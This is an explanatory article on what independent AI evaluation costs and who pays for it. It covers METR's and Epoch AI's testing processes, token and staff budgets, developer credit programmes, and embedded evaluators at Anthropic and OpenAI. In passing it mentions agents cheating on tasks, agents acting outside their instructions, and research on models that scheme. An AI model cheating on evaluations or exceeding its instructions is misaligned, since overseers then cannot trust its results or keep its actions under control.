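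Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour and a model always costs 3% as much for the same work. The table shows the cost of 1,000 runs on tasks of different lengths, and how many models a tester could test with $240,000 a year.

| Human time per task | Human cost per task | Model cost per run | Cost of 1,000 runs | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $3 | $3,000 | 80 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $24 | $24,000 | 10 |
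| 40 hours | $4,000 | $120 | $120,000 | 2 |
| 160 hours | $16,000 | $480 | $480,000 | None |

An employer who needs the work done saves 97% in every row by using a model instead of a person. A tester saves nothing, because it only wants to find out whether the model can do the task.

If time horizons double every three months and the tasks get longer at the same rate, the cost per run rises 16-fold a year. This already accounts for falling prices, because the 3% figure uses each new model's own prices. Actual costs should rise more slowly, since a test usually includes both short and long tasks and a tester can reduce the number of runs. But a tester with a fixed budget would still have to test fewer models, do fewer runs or use easier tasks.

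For a new set of long tasks, paying people may still cost more than running the models. If three people attempt each task and each model attempts it six times, the human attempts cost as much as testing about 17 models at the 3% rate, though the tester pays for them only once.

Open-ended research makes the budget even harder to set, because the task is never finished. METR has proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

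METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its very uncertain estimate is that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run on tokens and chips, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR had to let the agents spend past the point where people become the better value in order to find it. At $10,000 a run, six runs for each of four models would cost $240,000, and a model that kept improving beyond $10,000 would need a higher limit.

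## How do METR and Epoch AI decide which models to run?

METR wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, so it puts a small number of strong models through a long, labour-intensive test. Epoch AI wants to track AI progress more broadly. It runs many models on mostly cheaper benchmarks and takes the results of expensive ones from other testers. Of their published selection policies, only Epoch AI's mention the cost of running a test.

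### METR's test, step by step

METR calculates a model's time horizon from its results on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR describes the work for each new model roughly as follows:

1. Staff set up access to the model. If it isn't public yet, they also set up access controls and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in its API.
2. They choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set of tasks.
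3. They launch six runs of every task in a larger, separate test set, or about 1,000 runs. Each run has a token limit and a time limit.
4. They restart broken runs and repair faulty tasks.
5. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and review suspicious runs for cheating before the final analysis.

Keeping the two sets of tasks apart stops staff from tuning the scaffold to the tasks that decide the score. The scaffold options include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. A tester who skipped the second step could easily conclude that a model was weak when the scaffold was a bad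 match for it.

The check for token shortage has a similar purpose. A model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails it, even if it would have succeeded with more.

The process takes one to two weeks or more, but the runs should take only about a day of that, so cheaper tokens would do little to shorten it. METR says it is working on making the process faster.

### Extra work for open-weight models

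Open-weight models are often cheap to run, but they can take more staff time. METR requires a host that keeps no record of requests, because its private tasks could otherwise leak into a model's training data and no longer be a valid test.

The developer's own API is the obvious place to get a correct version of a model, but these APIs often have weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, according to Epoch AI's newsletter article. Testers may therefore avoid them for private benchmarks, and then have to find another host and check that it runs the model properly.

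For the article, Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science exam, through many different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, some rejected requests because of rate limits, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test, so Epoch AI had to drop the hosts that allowed fewer. On Amazon's service, the model performed equally well at all three effort settings because the chosen setting was not passed to it correctly.

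Hosts had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. Testers want results soon after a release, which is when hosting is least reliable. They often have to try to reproduce a known score on several hosts before they can trust a new score. According to the article, this is laborious and costly, and is one of the main reasons evaluating open-weight models takes so long.

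### Why METR skips some models

METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to evaluate notable releases but says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover them all. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help people assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. Sometimes it tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It doesn't list API prices among its reasons.

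METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, whatever its reason for running the test. This policy should prevent METR from leaving out results because they are dull or embarrassing, but it doesn't affect which models METR chooses to test.

METR's focus on risk probably makes it less likely to run weaker models. David Rein, the METR researcher, told Filan that the dangers METR worries about most depend on AI ability in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. METR would learn little about those dangers from a small model that is far behind in all three, even if its tokens were free.

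But Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, the three recent models that METR named as having no time horizon, were all well known. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given METR free tokens, so API prices are unlikely to explain why the first two lack one.

Staff time is a more plausible explanation. METR's update log shows 12 new results between 30 September 2025 and 8 May 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. A team that tested one model at a time, at two weeks each, would be slightly faster. But METR's staff also have other work. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes three lines of research: assessing risk across the industry, measuring capabilities (which includes time horizons), and testing how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI agents.

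The test was also becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. METR said it was prioritizing the measurement of very strong models. In May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and as of September the log showed no models added since. Testing more models on the old tasks might have produced more unreliable results. More money for tokens would not have solved this, but more money for writing tasks might have helped.

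"Limited capacity" can also mean a shortage of money, since staff need salaries. But an extra $20,000 would buy a lot of tokens, while covering only a small part of an experienced researcher's salary for a year.

### How large could METR's token bill be?

METR doesn't state its token limit in its description of the process. If the limit were 8 million tokens per run and all 1,000 runs reached it, one complete set of runs would use 8 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 to $5 per million tokens, that would cost $8,000 to $40,000. This is a rough upper estimate, not a figure from METR.

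The number of runs is also approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Six runs of each of the 228 tasks would make 1,368 runs, and the same assumptions would give a ceiling of about $11,000 to $55,000.

The actual bill is probably much lower. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours of human work, and short ones, such as working out which file contains a password, don't take millions of tokens. A run also ends early when the agent submits its answer. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged only about 115,000 tokens, and at that rate 1,000 runs would use 115 million tokens instead of 8 billion. METR's longest tasks need far more than 115,000 tokens each, but they are only part of the set. Caching can also bring the average price of long runs on a flagship model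 below $1 per million tokens.

The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out the development set and any runs that METR has to restart. If the model ran short of tokens, METR may need to raise the limit and pay for longer runs.

For comparison, two people working full-time for two weeks at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $16,000, so the labour could cost as much as the tokens or more, even for a tester who pays full price for them.

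Newer tests can have far higher token limits. On MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a single attempt may now use up to 10 billion tokens, more than all 1,000 runs in the estimate above combined.

### Lighter tests before release

METR also tests some models before release, usually on far fewer tasks. These tests can vary widely, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Mythos models.

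In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR couldn't establish a limit, and said that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks that were ready to use. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

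For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had API access for 10 business days and used it to run a small number of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 also combined API access with information from Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on the model's speedrun result and what Anthropic had told METR. For a broader view of how far AI is automating research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

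METR does not give token costs as the reason for keeping any of these tests small. Ten business days is barely enough for the full time-horizon process, even if nothing goes wrong. METR assessed both Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 under unpaid agreements, so Anthropic's fees did not limit the work either. Developer information can answer some questions that a few more runs can't, but outsiders can't easily check it. These assessments give a model some outside scrutiny, but much less independent testing than a full time-horizon measurement.

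### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is about 40 hours, well above the 16 hours beyond which METR had considered results on its old tasks unreliable. The length of task that the best models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

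METR again had people attempt the tasks to measure their difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

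Tests like the first one require a tester to pay for expert time as well as tokens. Software can mark a thousand programming answers overnight, but a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it is any good. Every run of an additional model takes more expert time, even if the run fails. Even if tokens were free, a small organisation could give this kind of test to only a few models.

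### What Epoch AI runs and what it imports

Epoch AI started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. It chose them because they were convenient to run, still hard enough to distinguish between models, and widely used. It later added harder tests.

When Epoch AI chooses among benchmarks that other organisations run, it looks for realistic, economically valuable tasks, careful evaluation and wide use. Cost also affects its choice, because it gives priority to benchmarks that would be "prohibitively expensive for us to run internally".

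The combined capability index that Epoch AI publishes shows how the work is divided. It draws on 59 benchmarks, counting old and new versions of FrontierMath separately:

- Epoch AI runs 13 itself. These include GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode, chess puzzles and a test based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*.
- It imports 32 from other leaderboards, including METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects.
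- For the remaining 14, it uses scores reported by developers. Most are older tests of language and knowledge, but one is Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Importing results saves money, but Epoch AI then depends on other testers' choices of models. If METR has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Epoch AI has none to import. Epoch AI also knows less about how others ran their tests than about how it ran its own. Developer-reported scores fill some gaps, but they aren't independent evidence.

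### How Epoch AI chooses models and settings

Epoch AI's top priority is to track the best AI performance, so leading releases from the main developers come first. It is also interested in the best open-weight models, models from outside the United States, and models for which it has an estimate of the computing used in training. These let it study how performance varies with openness, country and training compute. For its in-house benchmarks, it reports results only for models it can run itself, which excludes those that developers keep for internal use.

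Epoch AI's policy leaves more room for weaker models than METR's does. The organisation said in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) that it covered old and new, small and large, and open and proprietary models. It could often add results on the day of a model's release because software can run and mark question-and-answer tests with little help.

GPQA Diamond is cheap enough that Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times, which produces 3,168 answers per model. Those answers would cost about $950 at the $0.30 a question that one of OpenAI's o3 models cost in January 2025, and $1.27 at GPT-5.6 Luna's $0.0004 a question.

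Cost can still reduce the number of repeats. When Epoch AI compared hosts for its newsletter article, it ran each model four times per host instead of the usual 8 to 32. It gave cost as the reason, although OpenRouter had sponsored the credits for its platform. The benchmark was cheap, but running it on so many combinations of model and host was expensive.

For reasoning models, Epoch AI also has to choose an effort setting. Its index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across all settings and hosts, so testing a lower-scoring setting costs money but doesn't show up in the index. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI avoids much of this expense by using high effort wherever the API allows it.

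Some of Epoch AI's newer tests cover few models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, while Epoch AI's index covers 264.

### MirrorCode and FrontierMath

MirrorCode is probably the most expensive test that Epoch AI runs itself. A model has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, without seeing the original's source code. It can read the documentation and try inputs on the original. The 25 programs range from small utilities to programming-language tools. A solution counts only if it passes every test, including hidden ones.

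Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The model's version was nearly perfect, and Epoch AI estimates that the work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The paper also reports a run on one of the largest programs that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other programming benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task.

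Epoch AI uses fewer tasks for its public leaderboard than the original paper did. It leaves out the smallest programs and tests the other 15 in two programming languages each, for a total of 30 tasks. Each model attempts every task three times, so there are 90 runs per model. Each run may last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens. The paper set no time limit but allowed only 1 billion tokens per run, except on the largest programs.

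The seven-day limit makes it unlikely that all 90 runs would reach the token limit, which would take 900 billion tokens. The $2,600 run cost about $5.70 an hour and the gotree run about $18. If every run took the full week, testing one model would cost about $86,000 at the lower rate and $271,000 at the higher one. At $251 a run, it would cost about $23,000. These are rough estimates, since prices and speeds differ between models and many runs will finish early, but testing a single model could plausibly cost tens of thousands of dollars.

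This may be why the leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs, although Epoch AI doesn't give cost as the reason. There was also little to learn from them. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every tested model could reliably rebuild the small programs, while none could rebuild any of the largest. In the launch results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were also on METR's list of models without a time horizon, so a model that one tester skips may still get a demanding test elsewhere. METR also paid for part of this work through a grant to Epoch AI.

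A newer model can cost more or less to run on the same tasks than an older one. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on MirrorCode, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will be affordable to test just because the last one was.

FrontierMath needs fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. Even at the current flagship price of $40 per million, that would cost $1,720, less than the single 19-day run on MirrorCode. Much of the expense is in writing and checking problems that are hard enough. Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's three lower tiers and 40% of those in the top tier. FrontierMath now has a second version, and older models must be rerun on it for their scores to be directly comparable.

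Mathematicians contribute both the problems and the programs that check the answers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate set of unsolved research problems. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said in the organization's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that finding suitable problems is the main bottleneck. Burnham also reviews every problem, which limits how fast the set can grow.

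Limited staff time also slowed work on MirrorCode. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said in the same podcast that having three engineers would have made the work much faster. He guessed that AI tools had roughly doubled the speed, but was very unsure of the figure. The host said some new benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build. Adamczewski thought such spending could still be worthwhile, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it gets more powerful.

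### The limits each organisation states

| Limit | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money for runs | Not among its stated reasons for skipping models | Imports benchmarks that are too expensive to run, and cut repeats in one experiment |
| Staff | Limited capacity, with people reviewing suspicious runs | Too few engineers on MirrorCode, one reviewer for open problems |
| Access | Needs a secure host for open-weight models, and wants more information from developers | Reports in-house results only for models it can run itself |
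| Time | At least one to two weeks per model, and 10 business days for Mythos 5.1 | Often same-day results on simple tests, up to seven days per MirrorCode run |

METR's free tokens probably explain part of the difference in the first row. A tester with free access to a model has little reason to mention its price, while one that pays for its own runs has to consider the cost of every model and every repeat. Epoch AI's policy also has to cover dozens of benchmarks, some far too expensive for the organization, whereas METR has built its time-horizon process around one set of tasks.

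More money for tokens would therefore let Epoch AI run some of the tests whose results it now imports, and choose the models itself. Free or cheaper tokens would make little difference to METR unless it also had more people to prepare models, write harder tasks and review the results.

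## Who pays for independent testing?

Donors pay most of the staff at nonprofit testers, and developers supply many of the tokens used in testing. Customers fund commercial testers, and taxes fund government institutes. In 2026, developers also began hiring auditors and hosting outside evaluators in their offices, sometimes at their own expense.

### Donations to METR

METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. The initiative raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND, an American policy research institute, and METR's share was about $17 million. According to METR, its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives some public money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a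 small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

METR's fundraising has grown quickly. In late 2025, METR said each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. It raised almost five times that, $71 million in commitments, in the six months to August 2026. Some of the commitments may cover several years, so its annual budget could be much smaller.

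METR still took no money from AI companies as of late November 2026, though it said it used "significant free tokens" from them. In an earlier appeal, METR was open to donations from employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. But it now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

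In the earlier appeal, METR also said it needed money to compete for excellent researchers and engineers with AI companies, whose pay was rising fast. Hiring such people was its main constraint. METR therefore has too few staff partly because it lacks money for salaries.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI also depends on philanthropy. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which gave it about $6.9 million in 2023. METR also funds it through a grant for MirrorCode. Unlike METR, Epoch AI has accepted money from a developer whose models it tests.

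OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024 without naming its funder. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI had funded the work.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch AI was holding back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about it. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

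In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had used more computing and an older set of problems, so the score isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had no good way to rule out a breach, because OpenAI, as the funder, had received most of the questions with their answers. A developer that gives testers free tokens doesn't get that kind of access in return.

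### University groups and research credits

Academic testers have much smaller budgets. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had support from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton University, and OpenAI gave it API credits for testing OpenAI's models. The project spent $40,000 on runs, which would be a small expense for METR but is a lot for a university group.

Researchers without a large grant can apply to the developers' credit programmes. In 2025 the main ones worked as follows:

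- OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gave up to $1,000 in API credits, which expired after 12 months. OpenAI reviewed applications once a quarter.
- Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits for work on AI safety and alignment, and Anthropic reviewed applications monthly.
- Google Cloud's research credits went up to $5,000 for academic staff and $1,000 for doctoral students.

Grants of this size pay for question-and-answer tests but little agent testing. One pass through the five OpenHands benchmarks cost $3,095 for GPT-5.5, so a $1,000 grant would cover about a third of it. Alternatively, the grant would cover one $760 pass on SWE-bench Verified, but not a second. Google's $5,000 would have covered the $2,747 cost of one pass on all five benchmarks with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

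Quarterly reviews can also make it hard to test a model soon after its release. A researcher who applies just after a review waits up to three months for an answer, and by then the developer may have released another model.

### Commercial testers and government institutes

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its research on the AI market and runs private tests for companies. Its founders told the *Latent Space* podcast in January 2026 that no one can pay to appear in its public rankings. It has a business reason to cover many models quickly, since customers want to compare everything they might buy. Some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

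Government institutes have steadier funding. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is more than METR raised in its best six months, and the institute doesn't have to find new donors every year. The American institute had much less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, its first year.

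### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In an early statement, METR called its tests of new models for OpenAI and Anthropic informal pilots that lacked the formal access commitments it thought outside evaluators should have. Formal commitments came in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow a model through training and question the people who build it.

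The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments.

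Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from government. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, supplier and evaluator. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

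METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors pay the salaries of its team at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the team had begun work with employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, puts the team at six researchers. Anthropic gives them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's announcement also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and said that the company was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

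Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights in a related project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

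The blogger SE Gyges reports that METR tells journalists it has about 35 employees, so the six people on the Anthropic team would be about a sixth of its staff. While they are at Anthropic, they aren't preparing other developers' models for METR's own tests. In effect, donors who pay for independent testing in general are paying for closer study of one company.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its rules for them include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods.

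Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been the most open about money. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the lab nor its staff accept payment for the six-week project. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models that include at least one OpenAI hasn't released. It has accepted several limits:

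- OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends.
- OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If each person worked 160 hours a month, the project took 3,840 hours, which would cost $384,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. The labour for a single assessment of one developer would therefore cost almost ten times as much as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs of nine models.

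In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes what the other two will do. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems too. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also doubts that the programme as a whole meets a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

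Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Audits that governments ask for

Two government measures will bring in more paid auditors. In September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Illinois is the first state to require this.

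| Arrangement | Who pays | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors pay staff, and Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays staff, and OpenAI pays for computing and equipment | OpenAI |
| White House commitments | The developers, who hire the auditors | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
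| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developers | Large frontier developers |

All of this money goes to studying a few rich American companies. The White House list includes no Chinese developers, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and it also omits Mistral and Amazon. Audits don't replace benchmarks either, because an auditor may spend months checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments without producing a score that can be compared across companies.

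New paid work could even reduce ordinary testing. Auditors need people who understand how evaluations go wrong, and METR already struggles to hire them. If Accenture spends hundreds of millions of dollars on such people, nonprofit testers will probably have to pay more to keep their staff.

### Do free tokens compromise a tester?

A developer's free tokens normally work only on that developer's models. Suppose a tester has $15,000 and each flagship model costs $5,000 to test, so it can afford three. If one developer then offers free tokens, the tester can test that developer's model as well as the three it was going to pay for, so no other developer loses a test.

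The bias comes from the extra testing that the donor's model can get. The tester can run it eight times, at every effort setting and with several scaffolds, while running the other three models once. A better setting or scaffold can raise a model's score, so the comparison is fair only if the tester applies the same limits to every model. The donor doesn't necessarily benefit, because a tester who studies a model more closely is also likely to find more wrong with it. Finding out whether testers actually run donors' models more often would require their records.

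A developer can also take its tokens away, for instance after an unwelcome result. METR could afford to replace them. Twelve time-horizon measurements a year at $55,000 each, the top of the earlier estimate for one model's tokens, would cost $660,000, less than 1% of the $71 million. Ten investigations as large as its $400,000 inquiry into OpenAI's agents would add $4 million. If it had to pay list prices, METR would probably cut back on research that uses many tokens, but it could continue its main tests.

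A university group is in a weaker position. If it planned a study around a developer's credits and had no other money for tokens, losing the credits would force it to drop that developer's models or wait for another grant.

Even well-funded testers need a developer's permission to evaluate models that aren't on sale. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company decided which of its non-public information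 METR could disclose.

Access to a model's raw reasoning gives a developer more influence over a tester than free tokens do. METR could buy tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol like any other customer, but it couldn't buy the raw reasoning. A tester that depends on such access has a reason to avoid angering the developer, even if it has never taken the developer's money. Benchmark testers who use only public models, as Epoch AI does for its in-house results, face much less of this pressure.

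### The dispute over METR's independence

METR's critics think its problems go well beyond tokens. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with an unqualified no, in response to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Tokens are the main product that AI companies sell, so Gyges argues that a tester that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent, even if refusing cash is a reasonable ethical position. The tokens' resale value overstates what METR gains, since METR can't pay salaries with them, but Gyges is right that they are a valuable gift.

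Gyges also notes that METR's recent income includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. The $10 million is about a seventh of the $71 million, so METR could probably survive without it.

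METR's social ties to AI companies are harder to dismiss. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing a former partner or housemate. More donations wouldn't solve this, because METR recruits from the same small field as the companies it assesses.

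Gyges's last two points are that about 35 people can't keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication protects a report METR has already written but doesn't guarantee METR the access it needs to write the next one.

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the whole field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in an open letter. Many of these organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities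 and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test that both critics could use. Staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether an outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers give a finding less weight, and Gyges's case relies heavily on facts that METR itself published. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and METR's own staff apply the test.

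Apollo Research has a firmer rule, which bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. The rule doesn't cover friendships or donors' interests.

Anthropic's criteria are also mostly financial. It says evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial criteria, but it relies on Anthropic for access and, when working at Anthropic's offices, for equipment and desks. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. However, Accenture uses Claude Code heavily, so a falling-out with Anthropic could harm its business.

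An evaluator that meets all these criteria still needs enough people and computing to do the work. Apollo Research argues that embedded evaluators need deep, lasting access, and has called for them to have adequate resources. It is hard for evaluators to get those resources and stay financially independent when developers have most of the money. Anthropic can pay Accenture for a far larger team than the six people METR's donors can pay for at Anthropic.

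A pooled fund might ease the conflict. Several developers would pay into it and its managers would choose the evaluators, so no developer could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. The managers could also spend some of the money on testing models from companies that never hire an auditor, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Government funding could do the same, and a law could give evaluators a right of access that developers can't withdraw. Neither kind of funding was available when Anthropic signed its agreement with Accenture, so Anthropic paid directly.

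## Which models do tight budgets leave out?

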